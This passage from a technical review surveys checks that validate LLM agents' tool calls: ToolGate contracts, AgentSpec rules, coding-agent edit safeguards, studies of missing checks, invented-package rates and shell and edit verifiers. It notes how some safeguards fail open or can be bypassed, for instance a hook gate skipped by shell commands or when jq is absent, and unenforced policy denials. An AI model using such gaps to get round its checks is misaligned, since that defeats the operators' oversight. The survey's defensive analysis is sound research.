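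In Sadani and Kumar's simulation with 120 tools, hiding tools cut the definitions from 47,300 tokens per turn to 2,400. They label their figures for task success as projections from the token counts. They ran no live agents, so their paper is not evidence that hiding tools prevents errors.

### ToolGate's contracts

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines hiding tools with checking their results. It keeps a typed state $S$, a table whose entries each have a key, a value and a type. For the question "What's the weather like in New York today?", the state starts with the query, the location "New York" and the date "today". Each tool $t$ has a contract in Hoare's notation, $\{P_t\}\,t\,\{Q_t\}$. The precondition $P_t$ is a test on the state, such as "a location exists", and the postcondition $Q_t$ is a test on the state and the tool's result together.

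When the model asks for a tool, it describes what it needs in a sentence. A search over the tool descriptions returns ten candidates by default, and a small ranking model gives each a probability $p_{\text{rank}}(t)$. ToolGate then removes the candidates whose preconditions fail and rescales the rest:

$$p^*(t) = \frac{p_{\text{rank}}(t)\cdot \mathbf{1}[S \models P_t]}{\sum_{t'} p_{\text{rank}}(t')\cdot \mathbf{1}[S \models P_{t'}]}.$$

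The indicator $\mathbf{1}[S \models P_t]$ is 1 if the state $S$ satisfies the precondition $P_t$ and 0 otherwise. If three candidates have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first fails its precondition, renormalizing gives the other two probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

After the chosen tool runs, ToolGate tests its result against $Q_t$. If the result passes, ToolGate adds it to the state. Otherwise, ToolGate discards it and tries the next candidate. In the weather example, the first tool returns a temperature of 72 and "sunny", but its contract also requires the humidity. ToolGate discards this answer, although it would have satisfied most users, and calls a second weather service that returns all three.

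Unlike a weather query, a write might do harm if it is repeated. Xiao and colleagues note that, in their own system, suppressing a result doesn't undo the effects of the call that produced it. If a tool sent an email and returned a malformed receipt, a scaffold that followed ToolGate's procedure could send the email again with another tool.

ToolGate also checks preconditions against its own record, much as STRIPS checked them against its model of the world. In a worked example, the precondition for a file-listing tool is that the current directory appears in the stored copy of the file system. If another program has since deleted the directory, the precondition still holds. So "verified" here means that a result once passed its contract, and confirming that it is still true would require a live probe.

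Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 web interfaces, and on three of the six task areas in MCP-Universe, which uses real MCP servers. They also removed each check in turn. The table gives average success on the MCP-Universe tasks. ReACT is a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, and ToolChain* is the strongest competing method.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
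|---|---|---|
| ReACT | 36.0% | 25.6% |
| ToolChain* | 51.5% | 34.2% |
| ToolGate without either check | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| ToolGate | 57.0% | 38.0% |

With GPT-5.2, the precondition check adds 4.5 points and the postcondition check adds 10.8. The larger gain from the postcondition check is plausible if many of the tools look things up, since a bad lookup usually returns an empty result and does no damage. On MCP-Universe, 6.3% of all calls failed the postcondition because the result was empty, often with a status code that indicated success. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much the checks help against harmful writes.

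The samples are also small. GPT-5.2 beat ToolChain* by only two of the 33 repository tasks (45.45% against 39.39%) and two of the 40 financial tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test environment was largely static, so it would not show what happens when the recorded state goes out of date.

The published ToolGate algorithm tests a tool's precondition before it generates the arguments, but the paper's breakdown of rejected calls counts invented values, such as false file identifiers (8.4% of all calls), and badly formed arguments (5.1%) as precondition failures. Either the implementation has another check that the algorithm omits, or the categories mean something different. The paper's conclusion adds to the doubt by describing ToolGate as a method for evaluating when models should refuse to use a tool.

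### AgentSpec's rules

A ToolGate contract states what a tool needs. *AgentSpec* (2025) starts from what a user wants to prevent. It offers a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The trigger can be a change of state, a proposed action, the end of the task or an event specific to the application. A rule might look roughly like this:

```
rule @confirm_external_delete
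trigger before_action
check is_delete outside_project
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The conditions describe the dangerous case and trigger the response when true, whereas a precondition gate acts when a predicate is false. The rule above doesn't test whether the file exists. The user wants to be asked before a file outside the project is deleted, even if the deletion would work.

Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model review its proposed action. This review leaves the decision with the same model, and it helped little when Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini reconsider its own actions.

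AgentSpec and precondition contracts can share a scaffold because both intervene just before the action. A tool's developer needs to write the contracts, knowing for example that a move requires an existing directory, but the AgentSpec rules need to come from the user or the company, because only they know which deletions need approval.

### Checks in current coding agents

Coding agents already contain several precondition checks, many of them in the tool that edits files. Claude Code's edit tool replaces one piece of text in a file with another. According to Southbridge Research, which reconstructed the tool's code, the tool keeps a record of the files the model has read. If the target file isn't in that record, the edit fails with an instruction to read the file first. The edit tool in *claude-agent 0.2.25*, a third-party library from 2026, also returns an error if the model hasn't read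 the file.

This check directly addresses the failure to look first that caused trouble in Jiang and colleagues' failed runs. It prevents the agent from editing a file based only on what the model learned in training. But it doesn't establish that the model read the relevant part of the file, or that the text is still in the prompt after the scaffold has summarised older results.

The Southbridge reconstruction shows a second error, which occurs when the file's modification time differs from the recorded time. The edit fails, and the agent has to read the file again. A formatter, the user or another agent may have changed the file. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an analysis from 2026, describes two such comparisons, the first of which spares the user from approving an edit to a file that has already changed. A modification time is only a proxy for content, so a program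 that saves the file without altering it would presumably cause a false block and one extra read.

The text to be replaced must also match the file. Machina's 2026 guide to Claude Code specifies an exact match, including spaces and indentation. According to the documentation of atloop, a small agent, the tool returns an error if the old text doesn't occur in the file. If it occurs more than once, the tool returns the number of matches and a request for more context, unless the model has asked to replace them all. Without the check for multiple matches, an edit meant for one function could change another that contains the same line.

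Some tools give up this protection for convenience. When the exact text is missing, the edit tool in open-agent-tools-coder's *Source code for oats.tool.edit* looks for the closest block with more than 80% similarity. This allows edits with slightly wrong indentation to succeed, but the tool can also change a near-duplicate of the intended block and report success, where an exact-match check would have returned an error. The tool description given to the model still requires an exact match.

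Machina's guide also requires an absolute path, as does the tool description in *Edit*, a book chapter from April 2025. An absolute path refers to the same file regardless of the working directory, unlike a relative path such as `src/app.py`. The description in *Edit* also includes an instruction to verify that the parent directory exists before creating a file, but the model may not follow it.

Developers who build their own scaffold may have to write precondition checks themselves. With Anthropic's text editor tool, the model only requests a text replacement, and the developer's application makes the change and returns the result.

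Claude Code also lets users write their own checks. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a `PreToolUse` hook runs after the model has produced the arguments and before the scaffold processes the call. The hook receives the call as JSON and can deny it, in which case the model sees the reason. Anthropic notes that a script that exits normally and prints nothing has not approved the call, which still goes through the usual permission process.

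A short example script in Anthropic's hooks guide protects certain files from edits. It extracts the path from the call and blocks the edit if the path contains `.env`, `package-lock.json` or `.git/`. Even a gate this small can easily block too much or too little. It would also block edits to a harmless file called `.env.example`, and because it runs only for the `Edit` and `Write` tools, a shell command that overwrites `.env` doesn't trigger it. The script uses a separate program, `jq`, to extract the path. If `jq` isn't installed, the path comes out empty, nothing matches and the script exits normally, so this gate fails open too.

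Permission rules are less flexible but need no script. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids reading a path also blocks edits and new files there, because the model has to be able to read back what it changes. According to Anthropic, this has applied to edits since version 2.1.208 and to new files since version 2.1.228.

### How much of the needed checking is missing

In an October 2026 study, Weng and colleagues looked for missing checks in 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. The study covers 496 places in the code where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. Its contracts apply to the call to the model, so a precondition restricts what the model receives. A check on the resulting tool call counts as a postcondition because it determines whether the program accepts the reply.

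A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the study needed an independent standard. Its authors divided the work among four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol:

- One read the code and described what each model call had to achieve, without mentioning the existing checks.
- Another saw only that description and derived the constraints the call needs. It could include a constraint only if it could give an example of a failure that would occur without it, and only if the constraint rejected no legitimate reply.
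- A third saw only the code and listed the constraints it enforces.
- The last compared the two lists.

Three of the authors reviewed the results, in full or in samples, and made 17,428 judgments.

The code fully met 37% of the 2,699 constraints that the calls needed and partially checked another 39%, covering only some values or some paths through the program. About 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the model call, but only 5.3% met every constraint. Postconditions had the largest gap, with 72% unmet. Programs often tested whether a reply could be parsed and less often whether its content was acceptable.

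In 28 of the 40 systems, the program ran at least some proposed actions without properly checking that they were among the ones offered to the model. Goose, a general-purpose agent, accepted the names of tools it hadn't offered. In JARVIS, which assigns tasks to other models, the model chose a tool from outside its list of candidates in all five test runs, with no attacker involved. In Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy engine denied a forbidden click every time, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision, so the denials weren't enforced.

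Many constraints existed only as requests in the prompt. By the study's count, ordinary code could have checked 268 of these, such as limits on the length of a list. The market analyst's prompt in TradingAgents, for example, asks for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code checks only whether the reply contains a tool call.

Weng and colleagues judged that 83% of the 1,697 gaps could not cause a security problem, often because a later check would stop the bad value. Among the rest, they identified 60 distinct ways a missing constraint could allow harm, and 38 of these worked when tested. Small patches that enforced the constraint in code stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and closed 23 of them completely. The count of gaps also depends on judgment, since other analysts might have derived somewhat different constraints and the reviewers were the study's own authors.

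The study doesn't report how often agents test facts about their environment, such as whether a directory exists. It suggests that counting checks is a poor way to judge a scaffold, because most of these programs had checks in the right places but still accepted replies they should have rejected.

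## How often agents act on false assumptions: evidence from logs and generated code

A gate's potential benefit depends on how often agents propose calls with false preconditions. Before building their checker, Shan and colleagues counted such calls in 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold in which a model tries to resolve an issue, such as a reported bug, in a Python project. They confirmed a false assumption about the environment in 9,595 of the 120,801 tool calls (7.9%). At least one such call occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones.

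The models behind these runs are old and weak by current standards. The runs come from a public collection of 80,036 runs that the cloud company Nebius recorded in 2024 to train coding agents. Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents* lists fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B as the main models in the later rounds. The agents resolved their issue in only 17% of the collection's runs.

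Shan and colleagues also ran a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, and their automatic checker flagged 79 of its 475 runs (17%). This figure isn't comparable to the earlier one, because the checker misses some false assumptions that human annotators would confirm, and the 79 runs include only those with an error the checker could act on. The newer model may still make fewer false assumptions.

### How the log study found and sorted the errors

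Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one successful run per issue, which left 3,560 failures and 838 successes. Software selected only the calls that ended in an error, either because a command failed when it ran or because the scaffold rejected an editor command. Two authors then independently examined each candidate, using the run's history and the state of the workspace just before the call, and a third settled disagreements. In the successful runs, the annotators confirmed more than 800 candidates as genuine and rejected 43.

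The annotators also sorted the false assumptions by type and agreed on 95.6% of them before the third author stepped in.

| What the false assumption concerned | Calls | Share | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, paths and the working directory | 4,157 | 43.3% | 1,123 |
| Python modules, packages and symbols | 4,023 | 41.9% | 1,017 |
| The scaffold's own tools and editor | 1,411 | 14.7% | 225 |
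| Commands, tests and software versions | 4 | 0.04% | 1 |

The largest category, with 36% of the calls, was a wrong path in an editor command. The editor rejects such a command without changing anything. The Python errors include both invented names and imports of real packages that aren't installed in the agent's environment.

To estimate how much extra work these errors caused, Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes that each began with a failed call. They counted an episode as recovered when the agent successfully ran the intended command with the right file, module or symbol. Agents recovered in 1,120 episodes, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. Those recoveries used 39.3 million tokens in total, an average of about 35,000, so some must have used far more than the median. A gate couldn't save all of these tokens, since the agent would still have to find the right file or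 module after a rejection.

In the other 30.3% of episodes, the agent never retried the command and failed the task after a median of 18 more steps. The missing retry may not have caused the failure, since giving up on a command can be sensible if there is another way to do the job. These figures also exclude rejected editor commands, which make up about half of confirmed errors, because agents rarely repeat the same editor command after a rejection.

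### Errors cluster in some runs

If 7.9% of calls rest on a false assumption and a run has 27.5 calls on average, one might expect almost every run to contain such a call. With independent errors, the expected share of affected runs would be

$$1-(1-0.0794)^{27.5} \approx 0.90.$$

The actual share was 43.9%. The same gap appears when the failed and successful runs are separate:

| Runs | Calls per run | Calls with a false assumption | Runs affected if errors were independent | Runs actually affected |
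|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 30.1 | 8.2% | 92% | 46.6% |
| Successful | 16.1 | 6.2% | 64% | 32.3% |
| All | 27.5 | 7.9% | 90% | 43.9% |

This calculation treats every run as having the average length, which exaggerates the expected share of runs with an error. Many short runs and a few very long ones would leave more runs without an error. Lengths did vary a lot, and the longest run in Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* has 408 turns. But even if runs had the same average length and an equal chance of ending after each call, which would spread their lengths widely, independent errors would affect about 70% of them. So the errors probably do cluster, although an exact estimate would require the length of each run.

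Bad calls can cluster in a run because an agent that is wrong about a project's layout or a tool's arguments may repeat the mistake. Calls with badly formed tool arguments occurred in only 101 runs, but those runs contained about 12 such calls each. A missing package can also break every script that imports it. Because of this clustering, a gate would find no bad calls in more than half of the runs and about five in each of the others. If the agent learned from the first rejection, one message might prevent several later errors.

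The table also weakens the apparent link between false assumptions and failure. Failed runs were nearly twice as long, so they had more opportunities for an error, and the rates per call (8.2% and 6.2%) are fairly close. Shan and colleagues found the same pattern among issues with both a failed and a successful run, so issue difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But a run that is going badly for some other reason also tends to last longer and have more errors. *Beyond Final Code* (2025), an earlier study of Python errors during agents' work on similar issues, has the same limitation. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) summarises that study's result as lower success rates and more reasoning in runs with such errors.

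### Errors without an error message

Every candidate in the log study began with an error message, so the study doesn't cover silent failures. Annotators would not have seen the lost file in the `mv` example, because both commands exited normally. The 7.9% therefore probably underestimates how often preconditions were false, and it can't be used to estimate how many wrong changes a gate would prevent.

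In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied newer models with a method that can detect silent errors. They collected runs of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks scored only by the final state of the environment. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each of the 1,184 failed runs in full. The labels marked the decisive error (the one that in hindsight determined the outcome), the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

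Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12. It took until about step 16 for half of the failed runs to show a visible sign of the problem. An agent that waits for an error message will therefore often notice the problem too late, which is a good reason to check early.

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the failures to "epistemic errors", such as acting on false premises. That category is much broader than false preconditions. An agent that misunderstands what the user wants is also acting on a false premise, but checking the disk would not reveal the mistake. The study supports the view that false beliefs cause many failures in newer models too, but does not show how many of those beliefs a gate could test.

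### Invented packages

Logs record what happens when a model acts on its beliefs in a particular environment. Studies of generated code isolate those beliefs, since the model answers a programming question with no environment to inspect. Much of this research concerns packages, the libraries that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist.

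The main early measurement comes from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and checked the package names in them against lists of all registered packages. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were invented, with 205,474 distinct inventions. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

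Models produce some of these invented names at random and others consistently. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Asking the model again and comparing the answers would therefore expose many invented names but miss the most persistent ones.

When asked directly, three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real package names from invented ones in their own output with more than 75% accuracy, whereas CodeLlama accepted most names as real. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with precision and recall of 0.89. Even so, most of its warnings could be false in practice, because invented names are rare. If the test contained equal numbers of real and invented names, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly rejected about 11% of the real ones. It normally invents 3.59%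 of the names it generates, and at that rate roughly three out of four of its warnings would concern packages that exist. A registry lookup would avoid these false warnings.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five more recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Across 199,840 answers collected in April 2026, between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions were invented. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, had a rate of 4.8%, higher than either Claude model but within the range of the four commercial ones. 104 invented names appeared in the answers of all five models, so asking a second model to check the first wouldn't reliably catch the error.

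These rates are close to those of the best models in 2024, but the comparison is rough. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements. Spracklen and colleagues also used install commands, but they considered import statements an unreliable source of package names and instead asked each model which packages its code needed. The 2024 prompts had also been public for over a year, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

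Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight of them invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt, reduced this to 11.5%.

Both 2026 studies found that valid imports can be miscounted as invented packages. In the study of small models, treating Python's built-in modules as packages would have raised the rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov's earlier versions counted correct import statements as inventions whenever the module and its package had different names, as with `import yaml`, which is valid although the package is called `PyYAML`. After this and other corrections, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. A gate that looked up each imported name on PyPI would make the same mistake and block working code. It should instead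 test whether the module can be imported in the current environment, and look up names in the registry only for install commands.

A registry lookup can also let through a package name that a model invented, because an attacker can register that name. Once somebody does, the lookup and the installation both succeed, and no error reveals the mistake. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so most of the others may be harmless. At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

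The registry lookup fails here for the same reason that "`archive` exists" was too weak a test for the `mv` command. The agent needs a particular package, but the lookup only establishes that some package has that name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) makes this point and mentions lockfiles, which list the exact packages a project uses, as another source to check against. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) addresses a similar concern by defining invented packages to include those first registered after the model's training data ends, since the model can't have learned about them.

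### Functions that exist only in some versions

An installed package can still lack the function that the model calls. The SWE-agent logs may undercount these errors under software versions, a category with only four calls. When a library has removed a function, the error message is usually about a missing name, so the annotators may have put these cases under Python symbols, which accounts for 17.5% of all the errors.

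*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) reports that an earlier study of generated code found that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's predicted library calls were deprecated, meaning that the library's developers advise against them and may remove them later. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reviews several later tests. In one, GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of 116 Python problems that each specified a library version, even with ten attempts per problem. In another, accuracy was lower for recently released versions, which appear less often in training data.

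A deprecated function still works, so calling one doesn't violate a precondition. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored the same answers twice, first counting deprecated calls as errors and then accepting them. When the task was to write new code for a given version, the best of the specially adapted models succeeded on 26.8% of tasks by the first count and 31.7% by the second. When the task was to convert existing code to another version, the figures were 50.0% and 80.5%. Most of the apparent failures in the conversion task were therefore working programs that a gate should have let run.

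Other recent benchmarks try to separate the model's knowledge from the behaviour of its code. In one part of *LibEvoBench* (2026), the model must recall a function's parameters for a particular version without documentation or surrounding code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) runs each program with the exact library version in which a function changed. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) runs programs under both an old and a new version, and its tasks include functions that kept their names but changed their behaviour. A gate that tests only whether a function exists would allow calls to these functions, and the program could return a wrong result without an error.

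The failure rates on such benchmarks don't show how often models fail in everyday programming, because researchers choose tasks in which the version makes a difference. An agent can also run its code, read the error and try another function, which a model answering a single question can't do.

Looking things up may not help if the agent looks in the wrong place. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes how Zencoder, a coding assistant with internet search, failed a task involving a Bessel function, a standard function in physics. The right call was `torch.special.i0`, or `scipy.special.i0` if the installed version of the PyTorch library was too old to include `torch.special`. A web page can show that the function exists in some version of PyTorch, but the agent or a gate has to inspect the installed copy to find out whether it exists on the user's machine.

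## Experiments with checks on shell commands, imports and file edits

The checker that Shan and colleagues built, called StateMirror, inspects the installed copy. It looks at the agent's workspace, packages and tools just before each call, and it doesn't use a model. Its predicates fall into four families:

| Family | Typical predicates | What the probe inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Python modules and packages | A module can be imported, and it defines a given name | Repository, standard library, installed packages |
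| Files and working directory | A file exists, or its parent directory does | File system |
| Commands, tests and versions | A program is available, or a named test exists | Executables, test source code, version information |
| The scaffold's own tools | The arguments fit the tool, or a file is open in the editor | Tool signatures, the latest tool response |

Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and proposes `pytest test_sqlparse.py::test_tokenize -q` to run a single test. StateMirror first records the command and the working directory in a standard form. It then extracts the predicate `pytest_target_exists(test_sqlparse.py, test_tokenize)` from the part with the double colon. The probe finds the file and parses its source without running it, but finds no function or method called `test_tokenize`. The predicate is false, so StateMirror flags the call and returns a warning that names the missing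 test.

### How many bad calls StateMirror catches

To measure accuracy, Shan and colleagues used software to pick 2,508 calls whose output looked like a failure from failed runs of four coding agents. Annotators found a false precondition in 1,401 of them and none in the other 1,107. The researchers rebuilt the workspace as it was just before each call and compared StateMirror with several alternatives.

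In the table, precision is the share of flagged calls that had a false precondition, recall is the share of calls with a false precondition that were flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Other calls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 29.8% |
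| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 | 38.6% |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 | 16.7% |
| Flag every extracted predicate, without probing | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 | 89.9% |
| Code linter | 0.211 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 11.8% |

F1 is a poor measure here because 56% of the calls are bad, so flagging every call would give an F1 of 0.717. The method that never inspects the workspace flags nearly everything and so has a higher F1 than any of the model judges. The last column separates the methods better. The judges worked from a summary of the repository and the earlier edits and couldn't run commands, so their results don't show how well a model would do if it could inspect the workspace.

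The precision of 0.940 also needs caution, because far fewer than 56% of calls are bad in ordinary work. At the 7.9% rate from the older logs, wrongly flagging 5.8% of good calls would make almost half of all warnings false. But the good calls in this test all looked like failures, so they were probably harder to judge than ordinary calls. In a live test that supports this, StateMirror checked 3,829 calls across 385 tasks without blocking any, and 46 of its 50 warnings were for calls that failed immediately.

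StateMirror missed 390 bad calls in the benchmark. In 288 of them, it failed to extract the precondition from the command or code, or to reconstruct a file it needed. Only 13 misses came from the probing stage. The difficult preconditions are those the text only implies, such as which options a program accepts or which arguments a library function needs. Checking the imports inside imported files helped little, catching five more bad calls but wrongly flagging five more good ones. Checking one level deeper raised those totals to eight and eleven.

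Recall was lower, at 0.532, on 823 confirmed bad calls from successful runs. Many of these errors arise only while a program runs, such as when the code tries to access an attribute that an object lacks. Most wrongly flagged calls in the main benchmark involved files that the command itself or an earlier step creates at run time, text that only looks like a path, or temporary conditions that the reconstruction didn't reproduce.

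The median check took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 14.5 to 17.7 seconds for the model judges. But one check in twenty took more than 307 milliseconds, and the slowest took 11.7 seconds.

### Fewer steps, the same number of solved tasks

Shan and colleagues tested whether agents could act on StateMirror's warnings. They gave agents 100 bad calls together with the warnings, and the agents repaired 95. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced a missing name with a similar one that the package didn't export either.

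In live use, StateMirror blocks a call only if the false predicate concerns something the call needs, such as the program it runs or a file it reads. It allows calls that would create the missing file. It also lets an existing test file run when one of its dependencies is missing, presumably because the resulting error is useful to the agent.

The researchers then tested how blocking a bad call affects the rest of a task, using the 79 Qwen3.8-27B runs in which StateMirror had found a bad call it could act on. They replayed each run up to the bad call, blocked it and let the agent continue, with the same limit of 100 steps.

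| Average per task | Original run, warnings only logged | Rerun with blocking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 739.2 s | 622.7 s | −15.8% |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 | −6.0% |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 709,900 | −11.8% |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 | none |

The unchanged success rate makes sense because the environment would have returned an error for most of these calls. If an agent runs `python reproduce.py` and the script doesn't exist, it finds out with or without a gate and can then write the script. The gate saves only the failed run and sometimes a few steps of diagnosis.

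One task, fixing a bug in the web framework Django, shows where the savings come from. At step 7, the agent tried to run a script that imported a nonexistent package, `repro_app`. StateMirror blocked the call, and the agent created the missing definitions. At step 17, the agent tried to run tests from a file that didn't exist, and after the warning it found the project's real test runner. It went on to solve the task. Both commands would also have failed without the gate, with an error.

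Saving steps could still raise the success rate if many agents reached the 100-step limit, but the average run used only 56 steps. A trial of 79 tasks is also too small to rule out a difference of a few tasks in either direction.

The percentages apply only to these 79 runs. If the other runs in the set of 475 used a similar number of tokens, the saving across the whole set would be about 2%. The comparison is also somewhat noisy, because an agent that restarts from the same point may take different steps even without a block. The time saving is the least reliable figure because, as Shan and colleagues note, it varies with the model provider's speed and queues.

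### Commands that can't run as written

StateMirror often missed preconditions about command-line options. Althoubi tested checks for these preconditions on a benchmark of 9,930 shell commands for 482 installed tools. A fifth of the commands are valid and come from tldr, a volunteer-maintained collection of example commands. Althoubi made the rest by changing valid commands to have a nonexistent program, malformed syntax, an invalid long option such as `--recursivly`, or an invalid short option. Each of these four error types makes up a fifth of the benchmark.

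The verifier has three checks. The first uses `bash -n` to parse the command without running it. The second uses `which` to look for the program. The third compares the command's options with a list that the verifier extracts from the program's help text and manual page.

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax is valid | 50.0% | 0% |
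| Both, plus options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| Both, plus options except ambiguous ones | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The syntax and program checks catch half the errors because half the errors are of those two kinds. The mix of errors that an agent makes in real use could be very different. Althoubi also used `bash -n` and `which` to confirm that the commands with these errors were invalid, so the verifier was almost certain to catch them all.

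The absence of false blocks is more informative, because it follows from how the checks work. If the shell's own parser rejects a complete command, the shell can't run it. False blocks are still possible in a few cases. `which` doesn't find user-defined aliases or shell functions, and `bash -n` rejects a fragment that the agent intends to complete later. A command that installs a program and then runs it would presumably fail the `which` check.

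The option check depends on documentation, which is often incomplete. All 198 false alarms came from real options missing from the extracted list. For example, `grep` accepts the British spelling `--colour`, but a program that reads the help text may find only `--color`. The ambiguous options in the last row have one dash and several letters, as in `tar -xzf`, where the letters could be one option or three. Ignoring them reduced false alarms without missing any errors, but only because none of the invalid commands contained an option of this form.

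If only 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, about two thirds of the commands that the full verifier flagged would be valid. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only when the syntax or program check fails, and warning the agent about suspicious options.

The benchmark's errors are artificial, so it can't measure how often agents make these mistakes. Althoubi also looked at 42 commands from a Claude model, and all were valid. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%.

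### Why line numbers corrupt files

For file edits, Althoubi tested only the step that applies a finished edit to the file. The benchmark has 640 edits to 224 Python files, each with a known correct result. Before applying an edit, Althoubi slightly changed the file's indentation or added or removed lines above the target. This imitates a file that has changed since the agent read it.

A small example shows what can go wrong. An agent reads this file:

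```
1  def total(items):
2      tax = 0.2
3      return sum(items)
```

It wants the total to include tax, so it asks the editor to replace line 3 with `return sum(items) * (1 + tax)`. In the meantime, another program has added an import at the top of the file. Line 3 is now the line that sets `tax`, and the edit produces this:

```
1  import math
2  def total(items):
3      return sum(items) * (1 + tax)
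4      return sum(items)
```

The editor reports success and the file is valid Python, but the function now fails when called because `tax` no longer has a value. The editor could not catch the error because the instruction "replace line 3" contains nothing to compare with the file. Adding a line moves every line after it, so almost any edit further down goes wrong in the same way. With a one-line shift, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files, and none of the edits was applied correctly.

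If the agent had instead quoted `return sum(items)` as the text to replace, the edit would have worked, because the text had moved but hadn't changed. If a formatter had rewritten the line, an exact match would have failed without changing the file.

| How the edit locates its target | Correct, file changed | Wrong place without an error, file changed | The same, edits in several parts |
|---|---|---|---|
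| Exact text | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Text, ignoring whitespace differences | 57.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Most similar text (fuzzy matching) | 97.7% | 2.3% | 39.3% |
| Unified diff (quotes surrounding lines) | 37.5–53.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% | 100% |

Models also make mistakes with line numbers when the file hasn't changed. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) tested edit formats based on line numbers and found that models struggled to produce the right numbers, even when the source code they received was numbered.

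Quoting the text to be edited is safe only if the editor rejects text that matches in several places. When Althoubi had the editor use the first match instead, exact matching put 2.0% of edits in the wrong place. The rate can be higher for other kinds of text. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), 11 of 97 edits failed for this reason, although software had derived every edit from a correct solution. Repeated JavaScript boilerplate was one cause.

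When one edit changed several parts of a file, fuzzy matching put it in the wrong place 39.3% of the time and never returned an error. Each part of such an edit quotes less text, so more places in the file resemble it, and fuzzy matching almost always finds somewhere to put the edit.

Several coding agents accept inexact matches anyway. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an editor that tries nine matching methods in turn. One requires the first and last lines of a block to match but can accept a similarity of only 0.3 for the lines between them. In *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) found similar nine-step chains in OpenCode and Hermes. An OpenCode edit fails only if none of the nine methods finds a match, although the tool's description, reproduced in *AT-AT* (2026), states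 that the edit fails if the old text isn't in the file. These chains include safeguards that a simple similarity search lacks, so the 39.3% doesn't directly apply to them.

### An editor that refuses when it is unsure

Althoubi's own editor, Robust-Apply, allows some fuzzy matches but refuses the doubtful ones:

1. If the quoted text is too short, it refuses.
2. It looks for an exact match, then for one that differs only in whitespace. If there is a single match, it applies the edit there.
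3. Otherwise it scores other places by their similarity to the quoted text. It applies the edit at the best one only if the score is at least 0.90 and the runner-up is at least 0.20 behind.
4. In all other cases it refuses, and the agent learns which match was ambiguous.

The required gap in step 3 matters when a file contains near-duplicates. If two functions score 0.95 and 0.91, ordinary fuzzy matching picks the one that scored 0.95, but Robust-Apply rejects the edit because the gap is only 0.04. It also rejects the edit if the exact text occurs twice, since both places have the same score.

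In 8,320 trials, Robust-Apply put only one edit in the wrong place without reporting an error. The tradeoff is that it rejects many edits that would have worked. It correctly applied 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for fuzzy matching. On unchanged files, it applied every edit that quoted its target.

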